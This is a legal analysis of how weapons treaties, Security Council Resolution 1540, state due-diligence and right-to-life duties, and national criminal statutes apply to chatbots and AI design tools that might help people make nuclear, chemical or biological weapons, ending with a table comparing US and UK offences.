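Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, observes that the Security Council did not consider a link between AI and these weapons when it adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004. She argues that the resolution seems to leave out dual-use technology because its provisions concern things made specifically for proliferation, and she wants the Council to extend it explicitly to AI.

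Punzi's point about dual-use technology holds for means of delivery, which the resolution limits to missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems "specially designed" to deliver the weapons. Earlier drafts referred to systems intended for that use, which would have covered more. An autonomous drone built to spread a toxin would count, as Punzi accepts, but an ordinary farm drone would not unless someone had modified it. Her argument is weaker for related materials, because their definition depends on what an item "could be used" for. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst read that definition as including dual-use goods.

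Nicolini makes a similar complaint in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*. She notes that the resolution does not mention AI, autonomy or algorithms, and proposes either amending it or adopting a new one. But her study is mainly about AI-enabled weapons such as the drones used in Libya, and it deliberately excludes AI help with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A drone carrying ordinary explosives does fall outside Resolution 1540, but that is a gap in the law on conventional weapons. It has little bearing on a chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon.

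The main reply to both writers is that the core duties do not depend on technology. A law against making biological weapons applies to the maker whether he learned from a textbook, a colleague or a chatbot. Later resolutions support this view. Punzi herself notes that in 2016 and 2022 the Council expressed concern that non-state actors might exploit rapid advances in science and technology. Some governments already discuss AI as part of the resolution's subject. The UAE Mission to the UN has pointed to the risk that non-state actors could misuse AI to acquire or develop these weapons. At a 2025 meeting, Algeria's delegate said that AI had intensified the threat, according to the United Nations press service. These two statements are weak evidence of a shared interpretation, but they are consistent with the text.

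The reply works well for paragraphs 1 and 2 but badly for paragraph 3, where an outdated control list can leave a new tool uncontrolled. States could fix much of this by updating their lists, without a new resolution.

### The dispute over the Council's authority

Any attempt to add AI to Resolution 1540 would probably revive the 2004 argument over whether the Security Council should make general rules for all states. States normally accept such rules by joining a treaty, whereas the Council has only 15 members, five of them with a veto. Before 2004, the Council had used its Chapter VII powers to impose such broad rules on all states only once, in the terrorism resolution that followed the attacks of 11 September.

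In *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India*, Nambiar (2004) objected that the Council was assuming "legislative and treaty-making powers" that the Charter did not envisage. India refused to accept obligations from treaties it had not joined, or outside standards that conflicted with its constitution or national interests. Other objections appear in the United Nations' *Speakers in Security Council Debate on Weapons of Mass Destruction Express Doubts* (2004), the press record of an open meeting six days before the vote. South Africa said it would be unjust and unsustainable for the Council to enact global legislation requiring states to change their laws. Brazil wanted more respect for the independence of national legislatures. It also thought invoking Chapter VII was unnecessary because Article 25 already made Council decisions binding.

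Many governments also complained that the draft required all states to keep these weapons from terrorists but contained little about the nuclear arsenals of the Council's permanent members. Norway called non-proliferation and disarmament "two sides of the same coin" and argued that destroying stockpiles was the best guarantee against theft.

The sponsors answered that the danger was urgent and that existing law left a gap. A treaty might take years to negotiate, and Britain argued that only the Council could act with the necessary speed and authority. The Philippines accepted that the method departed from normal practice but thought it justified as an exceptional measure. France added that the Council was only setting goals and that each state would choose its own penalties and practical measures.

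Pakistan voted for the resolution despite its doubts. In its statement on the vote, *Security Council Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the Pakistan Mission to the UN maintained that the Council "cannot legislate for the world". But the sponsors had revised the draft three times and assured Pakistan that it did not prescribe specific legislation.

The process was more open than usual because more than 30 states outside the Council spoke at the meeting. The final vote was unanimous. But Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst point out that the meeting led to very few changes and that the real negotiations took place in private, at first only between the United States and Britain. They suggest that the test would be whether states accepted the resolution as binding and carried it out.

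The evidence since then suggests that states have come to accept the resolution. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN later presented a General Assembly resolution on terrorism that took note of it. In 2022 the Council voted unanimously to extend the mandate of the committee that monitors it until November 2032, according to UNODA's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. The objections remain, but they no longer give a state a convincing reason to ignore its duties under the resolution. They are still a reason not to read too much into those duties. The sponsors promised to leave the choice of laws to states, so it would be hard to argue that the Council implicitly required a particular system of AI regulation.

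### Crimes involving nuclear and radioactive material

Resolution 1540 requires states to prohibit certain conduct, but it does not define the offences in detail or set out what should happen when a suspect flees abroad. Several counter-terrorism treaties do both. UNODC notes that implementing the treaties' criminal provisions is one step towards satisfying paragraph 2 of the resolution.

The best-known nuclear treaty, the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), does not require states to make private conduct a crime. It covers only what governments do. Its nuclear-armed parties promise not to transfer nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", which would include a terrorist group, and its other parties promise not to receive them. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the treaty.

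The *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism* (2005), usually called the Nuclear Terrorism Convention, is aimed directly at individuals. It came into force in 2007, and the United Nations lists 127 parties. They must make it a crime to possess radioactive material, or to make or possess a device, with intent to cause death, serious injury, or substantial damage to property or the environment. They must also criminalise using the material or device, and damaging a nuclear facility in a way that releases or risks releasing radioactivity. For these last two offences, intent to force a person, an organisation or a government to do something is enough. A "device" can be a nuclear explosive or something that spreads radiation, so the convention covers dirty bombs.

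Credible threats to use the material or device, demands for radioactive material, attempts and complicity are crimes too. Because possession with the necessary intent is enough, the police can act before anyone tries to use a weapon. But a person who has only a design from a chatbot and no radioactive material has not committed the possession offence. A court would have to decide whether that person had gone far enough to be guilty of an attempt.

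Article 7 goes beyond the list of crimes and requires states to take all practicable measures to counter preparations on their territory, including measures to prohibit the illegal activities of those who "knowingly provide technical assistance or information" for these offences. This is probably the closest any of these treaties comes to describing a dangerous answer from an AI system. The word "knowingly" limits its reach, because a company whose system automatically answers millions of people may know nothing about one user's plans.

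The 1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material requires states to punish the theft, robbery and embezzlement of nuclear material, threats involving it, and unauthorised possession or use that is likely to cause death, serious injury or substantial damage. An amendment adopted in 2005 and in force since 2016 adds smuggling nuclear material across borders. It also adds interfering with a nuclear facility, if the offender intends to cause serious harm through radiation or knows that such harm is likely. That wording seems broad enough to cover an AI-assisted cyberattack on a reactor.

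The physical protection convention covers only nuclear material (essentially plutonium and certain forms of uranium) in peaceful use. It does not cover the theft of other radioactive sources, such as one from a hospital. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention also covers other radioactive material and military material, but generally requires proof of intent to cause harm. A thief who takes plutonium only to sell it could be guilty under the physical protection convention without intending to hurt anyone.

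### Crimes involving bombs, ships and aircraft

The 1997 Terrorist Bombings Convention covers explosives and other lethal devices, including those that release toxic chemicals, biological agents, toxins or radiation. States must make it a crime to deliver, place, discharge or detonate such a device in a public place, government facility, transport system or infrastructure facility. The offender must intend to kill, to cause serious injury, or to cause extensive destruction that leads or is likely to lead to major economic loss.

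This convention covers attempts and complicity, but it does not provide for prosecution until someone has at least attempted the attack, which UNODC calls a "serious limitation". Clear proof that plotters had agreed on a bombing and bought the components would not be enough. UNODC gives the example of unconfirmed press reports from 1975 that terrorists had stolen mustard gas from an American bunker in West Germany and threatened Stuttgart with it. Even if the reports were true, the convention would be difficult to apply without evidence that the thieves had delivered or placed the gas at a target. States can make earlier conduct a crime under their own law, and Resolution 1540 requires them to prohibit possession and development.

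Two transport treaties cover some of these earlier stages. The 2005 version of the convention on the safety of maritime navigation, in force since 2010, prohibits attacks with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons against or from ships when the purpose is to intimidate a population or coerce a government. It also criminalises carrying such a weapon on a ship knowing what it is. A companion protocol bans similar attacks involving fixed offshore platforms. The 2010 Beijing Convention creates similar attack and transport offences for civil aircraft, but its attack offences do not require a terrorist purpose.

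Both transport treaties make it an offence to carry equipment, materials, or "software or related technology" that would significantly help in designing, making or delivering a weapon, if the carrier intends that use. UNODC illustrates the maritime rule with the *BBC China*, a ship found in 2003 to be carrying uranium-enrichment parts to a North African country. International inspectors later saw engineering drawings and notes on weapon components in that country. UNODC says that shipping any of these items with the necessary intent would be an offence under the rule.

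By the same reasoning, a person could commit the offence by boarding a ship or aircraft with a laptop containing a biological design tool, intending to use the tool for a weapon. The tool would have to make a significant contribution, so evidence of uplift might matter at trial. Although the treaties name software, they do not cover someone who downloads the same tool at home, as most people would, because that person has not carried it on a ship or aircraft.

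The treaties also differ in how they treat helpers. Under the maritime convention, a person who intentionally contributes to a group's crime is guilty if he shares its criminal aim or knows of its intention. UNODC compares a taxi driver who unknowingly takes hijackers to a ferry with a friend who drives them there after they have told him their plan. The taxi driver is not responsible, but the friend probably is, even if he tried to talk them out of it. An AI provider that knows nothing about a user's plans resembles the taxi driver, but it would be more like the friend if its staff had read and understood the conversations.

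It is uncertain whether the maritime offence of contributing to a group's crime requires the group to carry out or attempt its plan. The Beijing Convention explicitly requires states to punish agreement to commit an offence, contribution to a group's offence, or both, even if nobody attempts the offence. The maritime convention is stricter on companies. States must be able to hold a company liable when a manager commits an offence in that role, although the liability may be civil or administrative instead of criminal. The Beijing Convention leaves company liability to national law.

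### The duty to extradite or prosecute

All these treaties are meant to prevent suspects from escaping trial by crossing a border. A state must have jurisdiction over offences committed on its territory, on its ships or aircraft where the treaty provides for it, and by its own nationals. If a suspect is in its territory and another party requests his extradition, the state must either extradite him or submit the case to its own prosecutors, even if the alleged offence took place abroad.

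The Nuclear Terrorism Convention and the Terrorist Bombings Convention impose this duty "without exception whatsoever". Prosecutors must decide as they would in any other serious case and may drop a case if the evidence is too weak, so the duty does not require a trial, let alone a conviction. A state may not refuse extradition merely because the crime was political. The 2005 amendment added the same rule to the physical protection convention. A state may still refuse if it has substantial grounds for believing that the request was made to punish someone for their race, religion, nationality, ethnic origin or political opinion.

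The nuclear terrorism and bombings treaties mostly do not apply to purely domestic cases, in which the crime takes place in one country, the suspect and victims are its nationals, and no other state has grounds for jurisdiction. Using a foreign chatbot would probably not change that by itself. But if someone at the foreign company knowingly helped, part of the crime might have taken place abroad.

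The duty to extradite or prosecute is weakest for biological and chemical weapons, even though experts expect AI to help more with these than with nuclear ones. Suppose a man grows a dangerous pathogen at home with a chatbot's help and flees the country before trying to use it. He has not attempted an attack under the Terrorist Bombings Convention, and if he left the pathogen behind, he has not committed a transport offence either. The BWC, the CWC and Resolution 1540 contain no extradite-or-prosecute clause. The country he fled to might send him back under an ordinary extradition treaty, but none of these instruments requires it to extradite or prosecute him. If he had kept radioactive material for an attack, the Nuclear Terrorism Convention could have required it to do one or the other.

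## The general duty of states to prevent serious harm

The weapons treaties and Resolution 1540 do not mention AI models, and they leave governments to decide when a chatbot or a design tool needs regulation. General international law narrows that freedom. Customary law, the rules that states follow because they regard them as binding, requires every state to take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm other states. Human rights law requires states to protect people's lives, including from threats by private persons.

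### Due diligence

Lawyers call this standard of reasonable care "due diligence". It is a duty of conduct, not of result, so a state that took the reasonable steps open to it has complied even if the harm occurred.

The classic case is *Corfu Channel* (1949), decided by the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states. In 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters and more than forty sailors died. The Court never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The Court said that a state must not "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. It recognised that a victim state can rarely collect evidence on another state's territory, so it allowed Britain to use circumstantial evidence to prove that Albania knew about the mines.

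The International Court of Justice went further in the Bosnian Genocide case, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007). In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed over 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men at Srebrenica. The Court found that Serbia had not committed the genocide but had breached its separate duty to prevent it. A state must use all means reasonably available to it once it learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. How much it must do depends partly on its capacity to influence the people involved.

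That duty came from the Genocide Convention, and the Court said it was not laying down a rule for every duty to prevent. It has since applied the same reasoning to environmental harm in its climate opinion, published by the United Nations as *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). Advisory opinions do not bind states, but the law firm Slaughter and May describes them as highly persuasive in its briefing *ICJ advisory opinion on States' climate-related obligations*, and expects this one to be especially influential because all fifteen judges supported it.

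Together, these decisions suggest that in a case involving AI, a court would ask what the state knew or should have known, what means it had to prevent the harm, and what it did.

The Court held that states must actively seek the scientific information they need to judge how likely and how serious a harm is. A government therefore cannot avoid responsibility by staying uninformed. If a leading AI company on its territory publishes an assessment concluding that a model may help people make weapons, the government should read it. A poor country without the experts to evaluate such an assessment has a better excuse for not knowing the risk.

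The Court also expects more from states with greater resources, and *Due diligence in international law* (Besson, 2023) lists control over the source of the harm among the factors that change the standard. Both factors suggest a stricter standard for the few wealthy countries where the leading AI developers are based, since those countries have the experts to test a model and the legal power to restrict it.

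The Court requires states to have suitable laws and to exercise "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement". A national AI safety law would be good evidence of diligence, but much weaker evidence if nobody enforced it. International standards, including non-binding ones, also matter because they help to show what a careful government would do.

The standard rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm. Because a mass-casualty attack is so serious, even a fairly small probability might call for real precautions. But the Court called the standard for climate change "stringent" partly because the science was beyond dispute. The evidence on AI uplift is still open to dispute, so a claimant could not simply apply the climate standard to chatbots.

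The duty's reach beyond the environment is also uncertain. According to Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow AI agents to be developed or deployed on their territory, including care about misuse by non-state actors. The word "arguably" seems right because, although the rule in *Corfu Channel* is broad enough to cover such misuse, the leading cases concern mines, genocide and pollution, and Samuel's *The Legal Character of Due Diligence* observes that the concept's potential reach is often unclear.

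### Why a company's act is not the state's act

Under international law, a state is responsible only for conduct attributable to it. This automatically includes the conduct of ministers, soldiers, police and other state organs, but normally not that of private people, with narrow exceptions.

The International Court of Justice set out the main exceptions in the Bosnian Genocide case. A group counts as part of the state if it is completely dependent on the state and merely its instrument. Otherwise, its conduct is attributed to the state only if it acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or "effective control". The claimant must prove those instructions or that control for the particular operation in which the violation occurred, so general influence over the group is not enough. The Court did not attribute the Srebrenica massacre to Serbia, although Serbia had given the Bosnian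 Serbs substantial support and paid some of their officers' salaries.

By that standard, an AI company's acts are not attributable to the state merely because the company holds a government licence or a contract to supply the army. They would be if a ministry instructed the company to assist a weapons programme.

A state can still be responsible for its own failure to act. In the climate proceedings, some governments argued that they could not be held responsible for emissions by private companies. The Court replied that the question of attributing private conduct to the state did not arise, because the breach would be the state's own failure to regulate those companies with due diligence. By the same reasoning, a claimant in an AI case would need to show only that the government neglected a duty to restrain the company, not that it controlled the chatbot.

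### The right to life

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids states to take life arbitrarily and requires them to protect people from others. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, interprets this as a duty to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats", which a state can breach even if nobody dies. Its interpretations are influential but not binding. The covenant does not bind companies directly, so it affects an AI developer only through the state's duty to regulate.

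When someone complains that the police failed to stop a killer, the European Court of Human Rights applies the strict test from *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), which asks whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person's life. This test would fit well if the police ignored an AI company's report that a named user was planning to poison his colleague, but it hardly fits the general risk that a model will one day help an unknown person attack strangers.

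The same court's decisions on dangerous activities are more useful. In cases about a waste site and a reservoir close to people's homes, it required states to regulate the danger in advance through licensing, security and supervision. This duty did not depend on identifying the future victims. An AI model differs from a reservoir because it causes deaths only if someone chooses to misuse it and succeeds. This may not be decisive, since the Human Rights Committee lists criminal and gun violence among the threats that states must address. If a state must regulate guns because some buyers will commit murder, it can hardly claim that a criminal's free choice always ends its responsibility.

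The larger difficulty is that human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's jurisdiction, which usually means on its territory. The International Court of Justice has applied the covenant abroad where a state exercises jurisdiction, for example in occupied territory. In the climate opinion, it declined to define further when a state does so. A person poisoned in one country by someone using a chatbot from another is not under the second country's jurisdiction in any ordinary sense.

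The Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised in 2017 that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad if the damage comes from activities on its territory. The European Court of Human Rights refused to extend jurisdiction in a similar way in 2024, in a case brought by young people in Portugal over other countries' greenhouse gas emissions. So the right to life gives a government a strong reason to protect its own population from AI-assisted attacks, but in much of the world it offers little to victims abroad.

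### The argument for a duty to regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI. They address the risk that AI might escape human control and cause human extinction, not the risk that people might use it to make weapons. They note that experts disagree about how likely extinction is but generally accept that the risk is above zero. They then rely on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay when the possible harm is grave or irreversible.

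Druzin and colleagues regard precaution as a general principle of international law that has spread from the environment to public health and dangerous technologies. They argue that the principle can require states to act as well as permit them to, and that human rights bodies have made it part of the right to life. States must therefore assess the risks of AI and create a legal framework to control them, whether the developer is public or private. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to later work.

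The claim about precaution's legal status is the weakest step in the argument. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that a World Trade Organization panel found the question unresolved in 2006, and that at least one scholar confines the principle to the environment. The climate opinion supports the claim only partly, because the Court treated precaution as a guide to interpreting other rules, not as a separate obligation. But the Court agreed with the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". This supports a more modest argument that precaution affects how careful a state must be once a duty to prevent harm exists.

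It is also questionable whether the precautionary principle obliges states to act or only permits them to. Its best-known statement, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, provides that uncertainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures". This rules out an excuse for delay but does not specify what states must do. Druzin and colleagues also suggest that developers should have to understand a product's possible harms fully before they may sell it, but concede that reversing the burden of proof in this way lacks sufficient international support. The International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden in a 2010 dispute over pulp mills.

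The human rights step of the argument has a similar gap, because the Human Rights Committee endorsed precaution when discussing climate change and environmental damage. Druzin and colleagues extend this to any grave but uncertain threat, arguing that the right to life would otherwise protect people too late. This is a reasonable way to develop the law, but it is still a proposal.

The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that governments should wait until they know more before regulating AI, because its benefits are certain and substantial while the extinction risk is speculative. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, accepts it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

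The argument is stronger for weapons than for extinction because people have made and used chemical and biological weapons before. Developers already test their models for the risk of contributing to such weapons, and states have accepted specific duties to keep them out of private hands. A court could require a state to take reasonable care over AI's contribution without deciding whether precaution is a general principle. It would probably still leave the choice of measures to the government.

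### A worked example

Suppose a company runs a popular chatbot from servers in its home country, the host state. In March the government's testing institute warns ministers that the chatbot can guide people with little training through making a biological weapon. The ministers do not question the company, order more tests or consider restrictions. In September a man in another country makes such a weapon with the chatbot's help and kills 200 people. His country, the victim state, brings a claim.

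The victim state would first need to identify an obligation that the host state owed to it. The most obvious is the customary duty to prevent harm from one's territory, and the company's use of local servers strengthens the connection to the host state's territory. If the man had run an open-weight model on his own computer, only the model's development and release would have involved that territory. The victim state could also cite the Biological Weapons Convention, but the host state would reply that nobody under its jurisdiction was making a weapon.

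The victim state would also have to show that the host state knew, or should have known, of the risk. Just Security points out that states usually answer only for foreseeable harm, and AI systems can behave unpredictably. The warning largely answers that objection, because the ministers only had to foresee a serious risk of this kind, not this attacker or this date. The host state might argue that the warning was not credible, so the court would look at who gave it, how they had tested the model and whether other experts disagreed. If the government withheld the documents, the victim state could ask the court to infer knowledge from the circumstances, as Britain did in *Corfu Channel*. Without a warning, the case would be much harder, because evidence as mixed as that from the early uplift trials might not have alerted a reasonable government to a serious risk.

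The victim state must then show that the ministers had reasonable options, such as using emergency powers, asking the company to restrict access, or passing new legislation in the six months available. It need not prove that any of these would certainly have worked. Governments have some discretion in how they respond, so one that had ordered a second test and decided to wait for the results would have a respectable defence, but one that did nothing would have almost no defence.

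On these facts the victim state has a good argument that the host state breached its duty. The climate opinion confirms that a claimant can establish a breach without proving that the breach caused damage, but to obtain compensation it must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus". Bosnia failed to meet this requirement. *Breach of the Obligation to Prevent and Reparation Thereof* (Gattini, 2007) explains that the Court found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide but denied any causal link between that breach and the losses from the massacre.

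The host state would argue that the man could have used a rival chatbot or a textbook, and that he obtained the materials himself. To answer this, the victim state would need evidence of uplift in his case, perhaps chat records in which the model solved a problem he had been unable to solve. It would also need evidence that a reasonable safeguard would have blocked that help. The company, which is in the host state, would probably hold the records. The victim state could point out that a wrongdoer is not excused because an injury has several causes, and that the Court can make a state pay for part of an injury, but the judges refused to presume causation even for climate change. The most likely result is a declaration that the host state broke the law and an order to start regulating properly.

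If the ministers had taken reasonable care and the attack had happened anyway, the victim state would have no claim for breach of this duty. According to a United Nations note, the law of state responsibility does not cover harm from lawful acts conducted with due care. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, addressed such losses in separate principles in 2006, but these are not a treaty. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds that the rules on compensation and liability for cross-border AI harm remain underdeveloped.

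Even a strong claim may go unheard, because the International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and a host state that expects to lose has little reason to agree. States that were not attacked might try to bring a claim on behalf of the international community. The Court allows this for climate obligations but has not settled whether it would for a duty to regulate AI, and such states could not claim compensation for themselves.

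If a state's ministers ignore a warning about a man on its territory and he then kills people abroad, the victims' families could try a human rights complaint against that state, but they would have to show that the victims were within its jurisdiction. They would not face that obstacle if he had attacked the state's own capital, even though the ministers would have ignored the same warning.

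## Turning a treaty duty into a criminal offence

Individuals can be prosecuted for chemical weapons offences once their state has adopted the penal law that the CWC requires, as Balci and Drobysz explain in *Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Law*. Each legislature therefore has to define the offence, and its wording may determine whether the police can arrest someone who has only a design on a computer.

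### Why ratifying a treaty is not enough

In dualist systems, such as Britain's, a treaty has no direct effect in the courts until the legislature passes a statute to carry it out. In monist systems a treaty becomes part of national law on ratification, but UNODA explains in its guide to implementing the BWC that monist states also need a statute, because the treaty sets no penalties for violations. Human rights law is a further obstacle to prosecuting someone directly under Article I of the BWC, since Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids states to convict people of acts that were not crimes when they committed them.

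The United States joined the BWC in 1975, but Congress did not create a specific federal offence for biological weapons until 1990. Congress added attempts, threats and conspiracies to the offence in 1996, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons*. Britain passed its own biological weapons statute in February 1974, before the treaty came into force.

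More states have acted since the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004. *Recent Developments in the National Implementation of Biological Weapons Convention* (de Vries, 2023) finds a clear increase in penal laws on biological weapons, but also a divergence between general laws and those aimed at terrorism. The difference could matter in an AI case because a terrorism offence often requires a political or ideological aim, so it may not cover a man who uses a chatbot to plan a biological attack on his former employer out of revenge.

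States also put the offence in different kinds of law. UNODA reports on a 2016 survey of 131 BWC members and 15 other states by VERTIC, a London organisation that helps governments write these laws. Common-law countries tended to pass a separate BWC act, while civil-law countries amended their penal codes. Some states covered biological and chemical weapons in one law, and a few used a general statute on weapons of mass destruction or terrorism.

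No agreed checklist exists for national laws, but a drafter can start from existing texts. nonproliferation.eu lists a VERTIC model law of March 2023 that covers both the BWC and Resolution 1540. For chemical weapons, the OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010) offers sample clauses, with blanks for the penalties and the fault element. The OPCW calls the clauses illustrations rather than model provisions.

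### Choosing the forbidden acts and objects

Article IV of the BWC requires states to prevent people from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining biological weapons. A criminal offence that covered only these five acts would be incomplete. UNODA advises states to also criminalise using or transferring a biological weapon, and assisting, encouraging or inducing someone to make or acquire one. It suggests that they also cover transport and financing, which Resolution 1540 requires them to prohibit.

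A national offence can easily omit the use of biological weapons, because Article I of the BWC does not mention use. Neither the main American biological weapons offence nor the corresponding ban in Britain's *Biological Weapons Act 1974* lists it. The law of murder and other statutes would cover an actual attack.

The drafter must then describe the weapon. The British Act adopts the treaty's general-purpose criterion, forbidding any biological agent or toxin whose type and quantity have no peaceful justification. UNODA warns states not to change the ban's scope by adding definitions inconsistent with the treaty. A crime limited to a list of known pathogens would narrow that scope and fail to cover a new agent designed by an AI model.

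Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 expressly deals with new poisons. Its definition of a toxic chemical, which appears in a paper of the Legislative Council of Hong Kong, makes the chemical's origin and method of production "immaterial". The Government of Montserrat's *The Chemical Weapons OT Order 2005* contains the same rule for British overseas territories. The definition therefore applies equally to toxic chemicals designed by a chemist or generated by an AI model.

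A digital design is harder to fit into these laws because they describe physical things. The U.S. Code defines a biological agent as a microorganism or an infectious substance, or a component of one. A piece of synthetic DNA might be a component, but a computer file containing its sequence is not. Declaring such files to be weapons would be far too broad, since public databases contain the sequences of many natural pathogens. A legislature would do better to punish making or sharing a design for a hostile purpose. Even then, because a design is information, the law would have to respect constitutional protection for speech.

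The word "develop" in the statutes may already cover some weapon design done with AI. Engineers develop an aircraft long before anyone builds one, and the statutes list developing separately from producing. On that reading, someone who uses a biological design tool to work out a new toxin for an attack has begun to develop it. The defence would reply that the law forbids developing an *agent*, that no agent exists yet, and that courts should resolve real doubt about what an offence covers in the defendant's favour. Neither the American nor the British biological weapons statute defines "develop".

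A legislature can specify that "develop" includes designing or modifying an agent on a computer. The word "includes" is safer than "means", because a complete definition might leave out work that the treaty covers. The law should also avoid criminalising ordinary curiosity, such as asking a chatbot how a disease spreads, which is not development on any sensible reading. Repeatedly designing, testing and revising a particular agent probably is development.

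Transfers raise the same difficulty. Article III of the BWC forbids transferring agents, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery, and a design is none of these. UNODA interprets the ban as including "intangible transfers", which could suggest that it also covers emailing a design. A drafter who wants to criminalise emailing a design should name designs or technical data in the statute.

Someone who tells an AI agent to buy equipment has, in practice, acquired it once the agent places the order. A court would probably agree, but adding a phrase such as "directly or through an automated system" to the offence would prevent an argument over who acted.

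### Proving a hostile purpose

A weapons offence has to distinguish poisoners from legitimate scientists, such as vaccine researchers. The Law Reform Commission's *Biological Weapons Act 2011* (2011) sets out the Irish approach, in which the offence of making an agent requires a hostile purpose. Britain's test is whether the agent's type and quantity have a peaceful justification, which lets prosecutors rely more on what the police found and less on evidence of the defendant's intent.

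The United States uses both approaches. Section 175 of its criminal code punishes people who knowingly develop, make or keep a biological agent "for use as a weapon", with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Since 2001 it has also punished knowing possession of an agent that is not reasonably justified by a peaceful purpose, with up to ten years in prison. The lesser offence would suit a case in which chatbot records leave it unclear whether the defendant intended to make a weapon, but he has a large bacterial culture in his garage.

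It would be a poor model for digital work, because a file has no meaningful quantity and someone could suggest a research use for almost any design. A legislature that makes digital design a crime should require proof of the hostile purpose itself, from messages, plans or other conduct.

States choose the fault element separately. The OPCW's sample clauses leave a placeholder, "[level of intent]", and a footnote suggests options from intention down to gross negligence. Ireland requires knowledge for developing, producing or using an agent. For keeping or transferring one, recklessness about whether it was meant for a hostile purpose is enough. Britain's basic ban does not mention a state of mind, but English courts normally presume that a serious crime requires one.

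Ireland's distinction would work well for AI. Someone who hands a dangerous culture to a stranger without asking questions takes an obvious risk with a physical object. A recklessness rule for software would reach much further, because a scientist who publishes a useful design tool may know that somebody could misuse it. Legislatures that want to punish such publication should say so explicitly, so that scientists do not have to guess whether a weapons law applies to them.

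### Attempts, helpers and companies

Under the OPCW's sample clause, anyone who attempts the crime, conspires to commit it, or helps someone else commit it is as guilty as if they had committed it. Many countries already have general rules on attempt and complicity, so a special clause may duplicate them. The drafter still has to check that the general rules are broad enough, because Resolution 1540 requires states to prohibit both attempts and assistance. The general rules will usually determine whether a request to a chatbot counts as an attempt.

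American statutes differ on whom it is a crime to assist. Section 175 forbids knowingly assisting "a foreign state or any organization" with a biological weapon. It does not mention individuals, so prosecutors would have to use the general law of complicity against someone who helped a lone attacker. Section 229 of the U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons* forbids assisting "any person" in any way with a chemical weapon. The BWC and the CWC differ in much the same way. A new law should use the wider wording, because chatbots mostly help individuals.

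The drafter must also decide whether a company can commit the crime. The OPCW advises states to ensure that "person" includes legal persons, a category that covers companies but not AI systems. This definition makes it possible to prosecute a company, but the court would still need a rule for deciding what the company knew.

### Reach abroad, penalties and peaceful work

UNODA recommends that states apply their biological weapons laws to everyone on their territory and to their own nationals abroad. Britain's law covers acts abroad by British nationals and by companies incorporated in the United Kingdom, whereas the OPCW's sample clause covers only natural persons. Covering companies could matter when an AI company's staff knowingly help a weapon-maker from an overseas office.

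UNODA says penalties should be proportionate but severe enough to deter, and suggests that deaths or a link to terrorism could increase them. A drafter who makes digital design a crime might set a lower maximum penalty for someone who never obtained any material, because that person is further from causing harm and has had more opportunities to change their mind.

The exemption for peaceful work needs equal care. When the U.S. Congress created section 175 in 1990, it added that it did not intend to restrict peaceful research. AI developers and government institutes now need this protection too, because they test models by asking them for dangerous help, and some may need to check whether a design the model produces would work. Their work is probably "protective", a purpose the BWC allows, but a statute could confirm this for authorised testers who keep the results secure. Without these conditions,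 a weapon-maker could claim the exemption by saying he was testing a model.

Finally, the police need the power to search for evidence. UNODA quotes a 1991 law from Saint Kitts and Nevis that lets officers with a warrant search for documents, equipment and substances. A 2018 law in Niue, a small Pacific island state, goes further by letting inspectors use a computer to examine any data "contained in or available to" it, which might include chatbot conversations stored online.

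### How existing laws compare

Britain and the United States each have separate offences for biological and chemical weapons. The United States also has section 2332a of the U.S. Code, which covers the use of weapons of mass destruction.

| Law | Acts it forbids | Purpose or fault | Help to others | Acts abroad | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US section 175 (biological) | Developing, making, acquiring, keeping, transferring; attempts, threats and conspiracy | Knowledge, plus use as a weapon or lack of peaceful justification | Foreign states and organisations | By or against US nationals | Life; 10 years for unjustified possession |
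| US section 229 (chemical) | As above, plus use | Knowledge; no permitted purpose | Any person, in any way | By or against US nationals; against US government property | Any term of years; death if someone dies |
| US section 2332a (mass destruction) | Use, and threats, attempts or conspiracy to use | No lawful authority | General law of complicity | By or against US nationals; against US government property | Life; death if someone dies |
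| UK Act of 1974 (biological) | Developing, making, stockpiling, acquiring, keeping, transferring | No peaceful justification | Arranging transfers; otherwise general law | By UK nationals and companies | Life |
| UK Act of 1996 (chemical) | Use, developing, making, possession, transfer, military preparations | No permitted purpose | Taking part in transfers; otherwise general law | By UK nationals and companies | Life |

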